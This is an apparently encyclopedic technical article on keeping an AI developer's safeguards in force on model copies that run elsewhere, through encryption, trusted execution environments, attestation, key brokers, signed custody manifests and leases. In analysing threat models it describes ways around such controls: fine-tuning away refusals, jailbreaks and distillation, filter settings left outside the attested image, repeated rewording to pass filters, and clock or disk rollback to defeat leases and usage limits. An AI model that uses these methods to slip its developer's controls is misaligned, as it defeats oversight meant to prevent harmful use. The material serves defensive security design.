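# Technical schemes for binding deployer controls to AI model weights

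## What a developer controls while it hosts a model, and what it loses when the weights leave

Technical schemes for binding deployer controls to model weights are methods a developer uses to try to keep an AI model's safeguards working on copies that run on other people's computers. Many of a commercial model's safeguards are ordinary software around the model, such as filters, logs and an off switch. The model itself is a file, and anyone who obtains it in readable form can run it without that software. The schemes range from encryption to special training methods. Some are meant to prevent such use, others to make it expensive, and a few only help the developer find out afterwards whose copy leaked.

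### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

Training a model produces its weights, which the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, defines as the billions of numbers that make up a model. Rozenshtein notes that anyone with enough computing power can use them to run a copy. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes, and a cheap portable drive holds several such files.

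Inference means running the finished model. The computer converts the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. If x is the text so far and W is the weights, inference computes f(x; W) without changing W.

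Fine-tuning changes W. It is further training of a finished model, usually on a small dataset. Whoever does it supplies examples of the answers they want, a program measures with a loss function L how far the model's answers lie from these, and each weight then moves a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

W_new = W − η ∇L(W)

Here η is the step size. The procedure works the same way whoever supplies the examples. If a developer has used it to teach a model to refuse certain requests, anyone else who holds the weights can use it to teach the model to comply, commonly at a small fraction of the cost of the original training.

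### The controls around a hosted model

A hosted model runs on machines that the developer operates or directs, and users reach it over the internet, through a website or an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another). Every request passes through the developer's software, so the developer can place controls there:

- accounts and vetting, which decide who may use the model at all
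- filters that read requests and answers and block some of them
- limits on how much one user may ask
- logs of requests and answers
- bans on accounts that break the rules
- repairs to any of the above, which users cannot decline
- an off switch

Deployer controls are safeguards in the system that runs the model rather than in its weights. Refusals that the developer has trained into the model are not deployer controls, because they are part of the weights and are copied with them, although fine-tuning may remove them.

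Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, relied heavily on deployer controls in June 2026. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic said at the launch that the two are the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted for Mythos users. On Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by asking it large numbers of questions. A flagged request goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. That happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic also began to keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days to find attacks spread over many requests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the versions that followed in September were also a single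 model offered with two levels of safeguards.

Three days after the launch, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department invoking export controls. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department ordered it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Rozenshtein writes that this took hours.

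The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious this was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how access was restored. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms on routine coding work. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

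So a host can switch a model off within hours, switch it on again for selected users, and change its filter in between. But it can sort users only by facts it can check. Anthropic could not check nationality, so to obey an order about foreigners it had to cut off Americans too.

None of this would have worked on copies held by others. Rozenshtein points out that the weights of a model served over an API never leave the developer's servers. If customers had held readable copies, the same letter could have stopped further downloads and made some uses illegal, but the copies already on customers' disks would have kept working. In its own tests, Anthropic found that several other models could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5, including Kimi K2.7, which comes from a Chinese family of openly released models. An order to Kimi's developer could not recall the copies that people have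 already downloaded.

At that time, Anthropic also supplied models it could not switch off. The US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, has used dedicated models named Claude Gov since March 2025, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. They became the subject of a lawsuit after the department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists three layers of protection on the commercial Claude and what remains of each on Claude Gov. The training remains in place. A monitor replaces the safeguards that can detect and stop harmful use. It records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy forbids mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but it is only a contract,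 and Anthropic has no technical means to enforce it. Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model. To change one, it must train a replacement, which the department tests before approving. Anthropic had already told an appeals court in the spring that it did not have any kind of "kill switch", as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic, an interested party, supplied these facts, but the government offered the district court no evidence against them. The dispute matters for every scheme to control weights at a customer's site, because one of the department's stated fears was that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a military operation. An off switch bound to the weights would give a developer that power, and some customers will refuse it however well it works.

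### Keys, protected processors and attestation

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key, a secret number, can read it. A modern cipher with a 256-bit key has 2^256 possible keys, too many to try, so a sensible attacker tries to steal the key from where it is stored. The weights are also exposed during inference, because an ordinary processor can calculate only with decrypted weights, which are then readable in the machine's memory.

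A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor built so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter what runs inside it. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory and blocks all other software, including the operating system, from accessing it. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) in this way, creating what is called a confidential virtual machine.

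A measurement is a cryptographic hash that identifies the exact software loaded into a TEE. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and changing even one byte of the file gives a different number. A developer can therefore compute in advance the measurement that its own software, including the filter, should produce.

In remote attestation, the hardware signs a report identifying the software that a TEE is running. A remote party checks the signature and compares the software's measurement with the one it expects. That party can be a key broker, a service that releases the key to the weights only if the check succeeds, so a machine whose operator has removed the filter should never get the key.

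### Three ways in which weights leave

Under a licensed installation, such as Claude Gov, the developer lets a copy of the model run on machines that a customer or an outside host controls. The developer knows who holds the copy, chooses the form in which the file is sent, can require particular hardware, and can sue. It can use every kind of scheme, including splitting a model between a protected and an ordinary processor.

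If an intruder or an employee steals the weights, the developer has only the protections it put in place beforehand. An encrypted file is unusable without its key, but a copy taken from the memory of an unprotected server works as well as the original, and the only safeguards left are those in the weights themselves.

In an open release, the developer publishes readable weights for anyone to download, so encryption can no longer protect them. The developer can attach a licence, but it does not know who most of the holders are and has no technical control over them. US government policy does not make up for this. The White House's AI framework relies on voluntary cooperation from developers and leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

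| Kind of scheme | Licensed installation | Theft | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, with the key released to an attested TEE | Applies: the customer runs weights it cannot read | Applies if the thief has only the encrypted file | Does not apply |
| Signed release conditions | Apply where software or a key broker checks them | Apply only while the thief still needs the key | Serve as a notice, with nothing to enforce them |
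| Weights locked to a chip | Applies | Applies if the thief lacks the chip | Defeats the purpose of the release |
| Fingerprints | Can differ for each customer | Can show whose model it is, and whose copy if the copies differed | Can reveal later models built on the release |
| Training that resists transfer or fine-tuning | Applies, as a second line of defence | Applies even to a readable copy | Applies, and is the main technical barrier left |

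### Five attackers

A claim that a scheme is secure means little without a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker can do and what protection the scheme guarantees. The threat models for model-weight schemes involve five types of attacker.

- The file thief has a copy of the stored file and nothing else: no key, and no access to a machine on which the model is running. A stolen backup disk puts someone in this position.
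- The operator is a customer or host with full software control of the machine. It can replace the operating system, copy ordinary memory and pause or restart any program, but it does not open the case.
- The physical attacker can open it. This attacker can attach instruments to the wires between processor and memory, swap components or disturb the power supply.
- The fine-tuner holds readable weights (white-box access) and has a budget for further training. The budget needs stating in examples, computing time and number of attempts, since a safeguard that survives a hundred training steps may fail after a thousand.
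- The querier only sends inputs and sees outputs (black-box access).

One organisation can fill several of these roles. A customer with its own server room is an operator from the first day, becomes a physical attacker if it tampers with the hardware, and can become a fine-tuner once it has extracted the weights. A defence that stops operators but not physical attackers therefore protects a licensed installation much better in a third party's guarded data centre than on the customer's premises.

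Someone with only query access can attack a model without a copy of its weights. They can jailbreak it with a prompt that gets past the safeguards, or distil it by collecting a great many answers and training a different model on them. Anthropic has reported large-scale distillation attempts against Claude, and worries that others could release the resulting models without appropriate safeguards. Encrypting the original weights does not prevent distillation, because the new model has its own weights. The defences are deployer controls (filters, usage limits and logs), and a scheme that sends the weights to a customer has to include these controls or do without them.

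### Prevention, cost and tracing

Preventing unauthorised use of a model file is hard, because the first person to extract a readable copy can pass it to everyone else. A break on one machine may then undo the protection of the same model on all the others.

A more modest aim is to make unauthorised use require more money, time or skill, judged against the attacker's alternatives, such as training a similar model or downloading an open one that is nearly as good. Anthropic takes this approach to jailbreaks of its hosted models. It considers perfect resistance currently impossible, and it tries to make broad jailbreaks very hard to find and to shut down successful ones quickly through monitoring. Much of that strategy depends on hosting. Someone who repeatedly fails to jailbreak a hosted model leaves a trail in the logs and may lose the account, whereas someone fine-tuning a copy can fail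 a hundred times in private and then publish weights that work, which others can use with almost no effort. The resources needed to attack a hosted service are therefore a poor guide to those needed to attack a copy.

Tracing can identify a copy of a model after the weights have left the developer, but it can't stop anyone from running them. It relies on a fingerprint, a natural or planted feature by which someone can recognise a copy. A feature common to all copies is enough to establish whose model it is, but to find out which customer leaked it, the developer must have planted a different mark in each copy. Tracing can deter a licensed customer with a contract and a reputation to lose, but it does little to deter an anonymous downloader or a foreign intelligence service.

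## Weights encrypted to a protected processor: the Anthropic and Pattern Labs design

A developer can install its model on someone else's machines without handing over readable weights if those machines contain a trusted execution environment (TEE). The developer ships the weights encrypted and releases the key only to a TEE that is running approved software. *Confidential Inference Systems*, a June 2025 white paper by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, sets out a design for this. It covers design principles and risks but does not test a finished system.

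The design has three parties: the developer, the data owner who sends prompts, and the service provider whose machines run the model. None of them has to trust the other two. When the model runs on a customer's own premises, the customer is both data owner and service provider. The paper assumes an attacker who controls every machine, network and storage bucket outside the TEE, so the design is meant to protect against both the file thief and the operator. The paper treats flaws in the chips, including those that need physical access to exploit, as risks the design inherits from the hardware makers.

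### Why the weights must be readable during inference

A typical neural network layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights W to get y = Wx. If W is encrypted with a standard cipher, the product is meaningless, so the processor must decrypt the weights to use them. A designer can only decide who else can see the decrypted weights during the computation.

*CryptoTensors* (2025) is a proposed model file format that encrypts weights without requiring special hardware. Each tensor (a block of weights, such as one matrix) is encrypted with its own key, and software on the user's machine can fetch the keys from a key broker. The user needs only a Python environment to decrypt the weights and run the model. This protects the weights from someone who steals the file, but not from an authorised customer who controls the operating system, because the operating system can read the Python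 program's memory. Such a customer can save the decrypted weights and never contact the broker again.

Fully homomorphic encryption is the exception to the rule. It lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result, which only the key's owner can read:

Dec(Eval(f, Enc(x))) = f(x)

Pattern Labs and Anthropic set this method aside in 2025 as too immature for AI inference at useful scale and speed, but it has advanced since. On 30 November, De Poorter (2026), chief executive of the Belgian company Belfort, announced in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* that Belfort had run Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model with 8 billion weights, on encrypted prompts. Belfort's system, Bel-0, generates about two tokens (word fragments) per second on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which De Poorter says is more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes.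 Belfort's *Current limitations* gives a limit of 513 tokens per request, of which the prompt can take up at most 128. 4Nieuws' *Belfort AI* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that the running cost is about 600 times the normal one.

Bel-0 hides the user's prompt but not the weights, which the server uses in readable form and anyone can download. To hide the weights from an operator, a developer would have to encrypt them as well. The answers would then be encrypted under the developer's key, so the customer would need the developer's help to read each one. In a survey of private inference, Andreoletti, Lelli and Leidi (2026) see homomorphic encryption as the long-term goal and TEEs as the method that works at large scale today.

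### From an encrypted file to a running model

The white paper's procedure for releasing the key works as follows.

1. The developer generates a random key K and encrypts the weights with it: C = Enc_K(W). It can store C almost anywhere, including on the customer's disks. It then encrypts K under a second key that stays with the key broker. With this arrangement, called envelope encryption, the broker handles only a few bytes and never the huge file.
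2. The operator starts the developer's program in a TEE, and the hardware computes its measurement, m. The program is a general-purpose loader and contains no secrets, because the operator can read the program file before it starts. It can reach the outside world only through a channel to ordinary software on the host machine, which passes it the encrypted weights.
3. The program creates a temporary pair of keys: a public key pk, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a private key sk, which alone decrypts such messages and never leaves the TEE. The hardware signs an attestation report containing both m and pk.
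4. The program sends the report to the key broker, along with the encrypted copy of K. The broker checks the signature and compares m with the measurements the developer has approved.
5. If both checks succeed, the broker decrypts K, encrypts it again with pk, and sends back Enc_pk(K).
6. The program recovers K with sk, decrypts the weights inside the protected memory and loads the model.

The signed report has to include the temporary public key, pk, because all messages between the TEE and the broker travel through the host, which the operator controls. If the program sent pk separately, the operator could forward the genuine report with its own public key, and the broker would encrypt K to the operator's key. When the hardware's signature covers pk, replacing pk makes the signature invalid.

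Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the same procedure for commercial use, but splits the checking among several services. The key broker passes the evidence to an attestation service, which compares it with a store of known good measurements and can consult the chip makers' own verification services. If the evidence passes, the broker issues a token, which the program exchanges for the key. Nvidia notes that the architecture does not stop an operator from refusing to run the model or shutting it down, and that attestation cannot fix a bug in the approved program.

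The white paper is about secrecy, but the same check can also enforce a filter that the developer builds into the weight-loading program. Logs are harder to keep when the design also protects prompts, because the data owner should be able to confirm that the program does not save or log prompts in a way that allows later access. A developer that relies on reading logs to find misuse cannot offer that guarantee, but it can still run a filter inside the TEE that blocks requests and reports nothing.

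The procedure does not give the developer a reliable off switch either. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* notes that attestation typically happens once, at startup. The program then has the key, so a later refusal by the broker takes effect only at the next start, unless the key has an expiry date, as in the leases that the next section covers.

Two mistakes in running the broker would defeat the scheme without any attack on the chip. TEEs can have a debug mode that lets the operator inspect the program, so the broker must refuse keys to any program in that mode. The broker must also stop accepting old versions of the program. If the developer fixes a security hole but leaves the old version's measurement on the approved list, an attacker can run the old version, pass the broker's check, obtain the key and use the hole to take the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic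 call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" ("enclave" is another word for a TEE).

### Three places for the key broker

Encrypting the weights means protecting a small key instead of a very large file. Much of the security then depends on where the key broker runs, and the white paper compares three places to run it.

The most convenient place to keep the decryption key is the key management service of the cloud company that hosts the model. Such services can have built-in support for checking attestations. But the rule that only an attested TEE may use the key is then a software policy, and whoever administers the account can edit it. In the paper's example, an attacker takes over a developer's administrator account at Amazon's cloud, finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, and sees which key protects them. With one small edit to the policy, the attacker gets permission to decrypt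 the weights without using a TEE. The cloud company could also bypass the policy, so a developer that chooses this option is trusting a party that the design was meant to exclude.

The developer can instead run a broker on its own machine, so that a stolen cloud account no longer gives an attacker the key. The developer then has to build a service that stores keys safely and verifies attestations correctly, which the paper describes as a possible source of serious mistakes. The TEE must also reach the broker over an outside network, often the internet, and that connection needs its own protection.

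In the third arrangement, the broker runs inside the TEE, next to the model, and the key is created there and never leaves. This is awkward to engineer because some TEEs based on virtual machines have no permanent storage of their own and would lose the key on a restart. One workaround is to keep a TEE running at all times and hold the key in its encrypted memory. This arrangement is the least exposed to theft, but if the TEE is at a customer's site, the developer can't turn down a customer who has broken the contract, as it could with a broker on its own premises. The broker applies whatever rules the developer wrote before shipping it.

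The paper recommends logging every decryption, wherever the broker runs. For especially risky models, it suggests keeping the broker offline except when a TEE needs the key. It also warns that encrypted weights are worth stealing, because a thief can store the file for years and wait for the key to leak or for someone to break the cipher.

### From the CPU to the GPU

Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect the central processor (CPU), but large models run on GPUs, which are separate devices with their own memory. The weights have to move from the CPU to the GPU, and the white paper describes two ways to protect them during the transfer.

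A GPU with its own TEE can obtain the key directly, in which case the CPU only forwards data it cannot read. More commonly, the CPU also has a TEE, where a program decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the GPU, which decrypts them in its private memory. If the GPU has no TEE, the system can reserve it for the protected program on the CPU. The paper says this is not fully secure, because the weights then travel from CPU to GPU unencrypted.

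Nvidia's Hopper GPUs and their Blackwell successors (B200, B300 and RTX Pro 6000) have their own TEEs. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), the GPU in a Blackwell server starts in a confidential state and encrypts its traffic with the CPU and with other GPUs. It also disables timing and profiling tools, since these could leak protected data. Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each chip during manufacture, and the GPU uses it to sign its own attestation report. A verification service checks this report together with the CPU's before any key is released.

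Accounts differ on whether the weights stay encrypted in the GPU's memory. Asad and Grunseid write that they do. Yin and Wang (2026), citing an earlier study of the architecture in *The Serialized Bridge*, write that the GPU restricts access to its memory but does not encrypt it. Their own tests are consistent with this, since a long chain of calculations that never left the GPU ran at practically the same speed with protection on and off. Either way, software under the operator's control cannot read the weights, but the difference would matter if an attacker opened the machine.

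### A program that every party can rebuild

The program in the TEE can read both the weights and the prompts. An attestation identifies the program but does not show that it is safe, since a program that leaks prompts could still carry a valid developer's signature. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all parties to be able to read the source code, either because they jointly own it or because it is open source.

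Reading the source code cannot rule out leaks, because processors run a compiled version of it. An attacker who gets into the computer that compiles the program can add code that copies out the weights and does not appear in the source. The party that compiles the program could do the same, so the developer cannot rule out a leak of weights if the cloud company compiles it, and the customer cannot rule out a leak of prompts if the developer does.

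The paper's main remedy is a reproducible build, a process that always produces exactly the same file from the same source. One party publishes the finished program, the others build it themselves, and everyone compares the results. Each can then compute the measurement it expects to see in an attestation. Compiling the code, packing it into a container and packing the container for the TEE must all be reproducible. Where that is impossible, specialists can compare the compiled program with the source, or the parties can adopt a program that a third party has built and checked.

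A typical AI program also uses large software libraries, and a flaw in any of them puts the weights at risk. Anthropic and Pattern Labs advise starting from an empty system image and adding only what the loader needs. They also cite a 2016 talk at the Black Hat security conference, which showed that developers were downloading build tools for Intel's older SGX TEEs over an unencrypted connection. Anyone able to tamper with that connection could have planted malware in the tools.

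Open code could also help address the US Department of War's objection to Claude, that Anthropic might disable or alter a model during an operation. A customer who has read and rebuilt the program knows which commands it accepts from the developer. The customer and developer would settle in their contract whether to allow those commands.

### What RAND's two highest security levels demand

The white paper takes its standard for the most dangerous models from the US research organisation RAND (2024), whose report on securing model weights defines five security levels. The two works are not independent, because Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the RAND report, was at Pattern Labs.

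A system at Security Level 4 can likely stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, the kind that the top countries can carry out more than 100 times a year. Security Level 5 covers the few operations that the most capable states give top priority, and RAND requires only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them.

For Level 4, RAND wants developers to use TEEs where they are available, on three conditions:

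- The TEE protects against physical attacks.
- It generates the key that encrypts the weights, and stores that key nowhere else.
- It runs only signed code that someone has specified and audited in advance, and this code outputs the model's answers and nothing else.

The second condition rules out the first two places for the key broker, including the convenient one in the cloud. The first condition could not be met when RAND wrote its report, which notes that the GPU TEEs of the time had no protection against physical attack. The experts RAND consulted nevertheless overwhelmingly agreed that this technology was the right next step, though not yet ready for production. TEEs are also only one part of Level 4, for which RAND asks for four independent layers of defence and hardware that limits how much data can leave the protected setup, for example to 5% of the size of the weights per year.

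Level 5 requires every copy of the weights to be either on a completely isolated network or in a new kind of sealed device that keeps the weights themselves, not just their key, inside a TEE. The device would perform inference and limited fine-tuning but have no function for outputting the weights, and hardware in a tamperproof case would enforce these limits. RAND expected all models in production to run on such devices, including models at customers' sites, but knew of no existing one and judged Level 5 impossible at the time.

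### The cost on Blackwell hardware

TEEs slow a model down far less than homomorphic encryption does. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for hosted models, reports that the overhead on the earlier Hopper GPUs was below 7% for most queries. Three groups have since measured the overhead on Blackwell GPUs, each by running the same work with protection on and off. All three have a commercial interest in the results. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, Yin and Wang work for Phala, and both companies offer confidential computing.

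| Source | Hardware and model | Conditions | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) | Adapted software, answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, same model | Same | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, same model | Answers of 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen3-8B | Software as shipped | 34–39% |
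| Yin and Wang | One B300, Qwen3.6-27B | Default settings | 21% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300, same model | One scheduling option off, with and without protection | 1% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server, Qwen3.5-397B | Adapted software, 4 to 256 simultaneous requests | 1.0–7.5% |

The wide spread has a simple cause. Arithmetic inside the GPU runs at almost full speed, and the cost arises where data or commands cross an encrypted boundary. Asad and Grunseid measured an extra 12 microseconds each time the CPU submits work to one GPU. The added time per step of text generation is therefore roughly

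extra time = number of submissions × 12 µs

In tests, a 9-billion-weight model needed about 185 submissions per step, which should add about 2.2 milliseconds. The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, on a step that takes 4.51 milliseconds without protection. Software that bundles the submissions removes most of this delay. Traffic between GPUs adds further overhead, which software cannot remove as easily. This overhead is greatest when the model reads a long prompt and gives a short answer, and it slows training on eight GPUs by about 10–13%.

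The shipped software did badly for a related reason. It saves time by copying data to and from the GPU while the GPU calculates, and under protection the copying and calculation no longer overlap. Yin and Wang turned off the option to overlap them. The 1% in the table compares protected and unprotected systems with that option off. The protected system was still about 9% slower than an unprotected system at its best setting. Most of their figures come from single runs, so small differences among them mean little.

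Loading the model can take longer too, because the weights have to pass through the encrypted channel at every start. A 120-billion-weight model took 287 seconds to load with the standard software. Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds by opening several encrypted channels in parallel and preparing them in advance.

A loss of a few percent is unlikely to deter a developer who would otherwise have to give customers readable weights or no copy at all. But keeping the loss that small requires specially adapted software, and every addition to the program means more code for the parties to audit.

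### Several GPUs and the switches between them

The largest models do not fit on one GPU. Qwen3.5-397B, the model in Nvidia's test, needs about 397 gigabytes at one byte per weight, but Yin and Wang found about 287 gigabytes of usable memory on a B300. The white paper does not cover the connections between GPUs, so a developer of such a model has to get assurance about those connections from another source.

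On a B300 server, switches connect eight GPUs, and the host can divide the GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight for different users. Yin and Wang started two protected virtual machines at once, with two GPUs each, and confirmed that each could see only its own pair. They did not run a workload across all eight.

A program called Fabric Manager forms the groups and sets the routes through the switches. It runs on the host, outside every TEE. The protected virtual machine can obtain attestations for the CPU and each GPU and check that the connections are healthy. It cannot verify which version of Fabric Manager is running, how the operator has configured it, or where the switches will send the data. Encryption between the GPUs should keep misdirected data unreadable, but the developer must still trust the host to route it correctly. On a customer's premises, the host belongs to the customer,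 the party the developer wants to keep away from the weights. Yin and Wang suggest running Fabric Manager in a virtual machine that can be attested, and signing the routing tables.

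## Release conditions that travel with the weights: the Weight Custody Manifest

In the design by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, the rules for releasing the key are settings in the key broker. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published an open specification that moves these rules into a signed file, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), which accompanies the encrypted weights. The WCM is meant for closed models running on customers' own machines. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that customers are asking AI labs for their most valuable models but insist on running them on infrastructure they control, including sovereign clouds, which stay within one country's legal borders. After delivery, the developer has a contract but no technical means of enforcing it. Companies have mostly sold confidential computing as a way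 to protect the customer's data, but Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, says that "WCM protects the model from the customer".

### The signed file and the broker's check

The developer, which OPAQUE calls the builder, and the custodian, which runs the key broker, both sign the manifest. Siddique sets out its contents in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest identifies the exact weights and lists the accepted measurements, each of which stands for one approved version of the serving software, which loads the model and answers requests. It also states what evidence the hardware must supply, for example whether the GPU must attest as well as the CPU. An optional link to OpenSSF Model Signing, a scheme for signing model files, ties the weights to a record of their origin. An ordinary signature on a model file would show only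 who published it, not whether a particular machine may decrypt it.

The exchange with the broker follows the white paper, with two additions. The first is a challenge, c, a value that the broker issues for one request and accepts only once. The hardware includes c in the signed report, along with the measurement m and the temporary public key. A customer cannot reuse a good report saved from last week, because it contains last week's challenge.

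The second addition is the manifest itself, M, with its set of accepted measurements, A(M). Leaving aside the details of each check, the broker releases the key only if all of these hold:

- M is the manifest that the custodian has pinned in the broker
- c is fresh and unused
- the signatures on the hardware evidence are valid, and no revocation applies to them
- m ∈ A(M)

Pinning fixes in advance which manifest the broker should apply. Without it, a customer could write a manifest that accepts any software, sign it with two keys of its own and send it with the request. Both signatures would be mathematically valid, and a broker that checked only the signatures would hand over the key.

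### Binding a filter to the weights

Suppose a developer licenses a model to a drug company, which will run it on its own servers. The developer wants to keep a filter that blocks requests for help making toxins. It packs the filter, the loader and the program that answers requests into one image, the file the virtual machine starts from. The image's measurement begins with 7c41, and the manifest accepts only that measurement. When the company starts the machine, the hardware reports that measurement, the broker releases the key, and the model runs with its filter.

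Some weeks later the filter blocks a legitimate toxicology project, and an administrator builds a second image without it, whose measurement begins with e09b. The administrator cannot make the hardware report 7c41, because the hardware calculates the measurement from whatever it loads. Since e09b is not on the list, the broker does not release the key. The company still has the encrypted weights on its disks but cannot read them.

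The administrator might instead start the approved image and try to stop the filter once it is running. The TEE blocks access to its memory, so this fails unless the image allows access, such as through an administrator login. The launch measurement identifies what the TEE loaded, so it doesn't change if someone later logs in and stops the filter.

OPAQUE's public example makes the same comparison without a real filter or model. Siddique ran it with version 0.28.2 of the company's software kit. The program created a manifest, signed it with both keys and pinned it. A request with the approved measurement received the key. A second request, with its own fresh challenge and a changed measurement, was refused with the reason "measurement not in accepted_measurements".

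How firmly the manifest binds a filter depends on where the developer puts the filter and its settings. In the drug company's case, the possibilities include these:

| What the company does | Does the measurement change? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the filter from the image | Yes | The broker refuses the key |
| Raises the filter's blocking threshold in a file inside the image | Yes | The broker refuses the key |
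| Raises the threshold in a file on an ordinary disk, which the filter reads when it starts | No | The broker releases the key, and the filter blocks little or nothing |
| Switches off a filter on a separate server in front of the model | No | The broker releases the key, and requests reach the model unfiltered |
| Disconnects a remote classifier that the filter consults | No | The outcome depends on whether the approved software answers without it |

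A developer can close these gaps with deliberate work. It can put the settings inside the image or have the filter accept only settings the developer has signed. The image should allow access to the model only through the filter, and should reject requests when a remote check fails. Requiring the remote check makes the model depend on a network connection, which many customers with their own machines want to avoid.

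Even a well-bound filter is no better than it was when it was approved. The drug company's staff can reword a request thousands of times until one version gets through, and if the filter sends no reports, nobody at the developer will notice.

A usage limit is harder to bind than a filter because the software has to keep a count of the requests it has answered. If the software stores the count on the customer's disk, the customer can lower it by restoring an earlier copy of the disk. A broker that the customer does not control could keep the count instead, provided the software has to contact the broker regularly.

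### Approved software that leaks

As Siddique writes for the Agentic AI Foundation, someone has to review the serving software for any path that could export readable weights or keys, because approval does not remove an export function.

Approved software can expose the weights through a function that looks harmless. For example, a server that lets customers fine-tune the model may save the result to disk, and if it saves the whole model unencrypted, the customer has readable weights. A crash report that includes a copy of the machine's memory could expose them by accident. The white paper's remedies, open source code and reproducible builds, therefore matter as much here as the manifest. OPAQUE has taken a small step in this direction. It has said that two independent builds of its own kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. Each developer's serving software is much larger and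 would still have to be checked separately.

### Leases and the cost of a short one

WCM specifies renewable authorisation to maintain control after startup. The software in the TEE must renew its permission at set intervals, and if the permission lapses, it must stop answering requests and wipe its key. This rule is part of the approved software, so a customer who removes it changes the software's measurement and cannot get the key at the next start.

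The length of the lease determines how much control the developer has. Let T be the length of a lease and r the time between renewals, with r shorter than T. If the broker refuses all renewals from some moment on, the last successful one happened at most r earlier, so the model stops after a delay d of

T − r ≤ d ≤ T

With a 24-hour lease and a renewal every six hours, a customer who has broken the contract keeps the model for another 18 to 24 hours. Once the lease runs out, the software must treat a refused renewal and a broken connection the same way, so a customer whose network fails also has 18 to 24 hours to repair it. The developer cannot cut off a customer in breach sooner without also giving customers less time to repair their networks.

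Leases also give the developer a way to repair a filter. The developer builds a new image, the developer and custodian sign a new manifest, and the broker stops renewing permission for the old measurement. Every machine still running the old filter stops within T. The developer cannot do this alone, since the custodian has to sign and the customer has to install the new image.

Siddique acknowledges two remaining practical problems. First, the software needs a trustworthy clock. If it takes the time from the host machine, the operator can slow the clock and stretch a one-day lease over a month. Second, wiping the key is difficult. The reference code is in Python, and a change of status in a Python program does not prove that the key has gone from memory. The decrypted weights are in protected memory too, so deleting the key has little effect until the software also stops using the weights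 and clears them.

### What OPAQUE tested

The specification is a pre-1.0 developer preview with a public suite of 91 test cases, divided into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10 cases. The tests cover the manifest's signatures, the decision to release the key, custody while the model runs, and the lineage of derived models. The reference software passes all 91.

These results show that the code follows its own rules. The tests use synthetic evidence, with certificates that OPAQUE created for them instead of a chip maker's certificates, and they skip the cryptographic checks on GPUs. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process with a placeholder key, so it has no protected memory to attack and no encrypted model to decrypt. Siddique calls the suite a self-test and says it is not independent certification.

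OPAQUE also reports running the exchange on an Nvidia H100 GPU and, separately, on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. That is better evidence that real chips can supply the required reports. But it comes from the company alone, and a successful exchange is little evidence of how the system would fare against a customer determined to get the weights out. Cloud servers also sit in someone else's guarded building, while WCM's intended customer has the machine on its own premises. This matters because, as Pogorelec points out, if an attacker has extracted a signing key from a chip, the broker cannot tell the attacker's signatures from the chip's own. OPAQUE refers users to the research on such physical attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem.

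### Gemini on customers' premises

Google already sells closed models for use on customers' premises through Google Distributed Cloud. Sambi (2026) describes two versions in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*. The connected version runs on the customer's hardware with software that Google manages. The air-gapped version runs on hardware that Google supplies and has no connection to outside networks. Google offers Gemini models on both.

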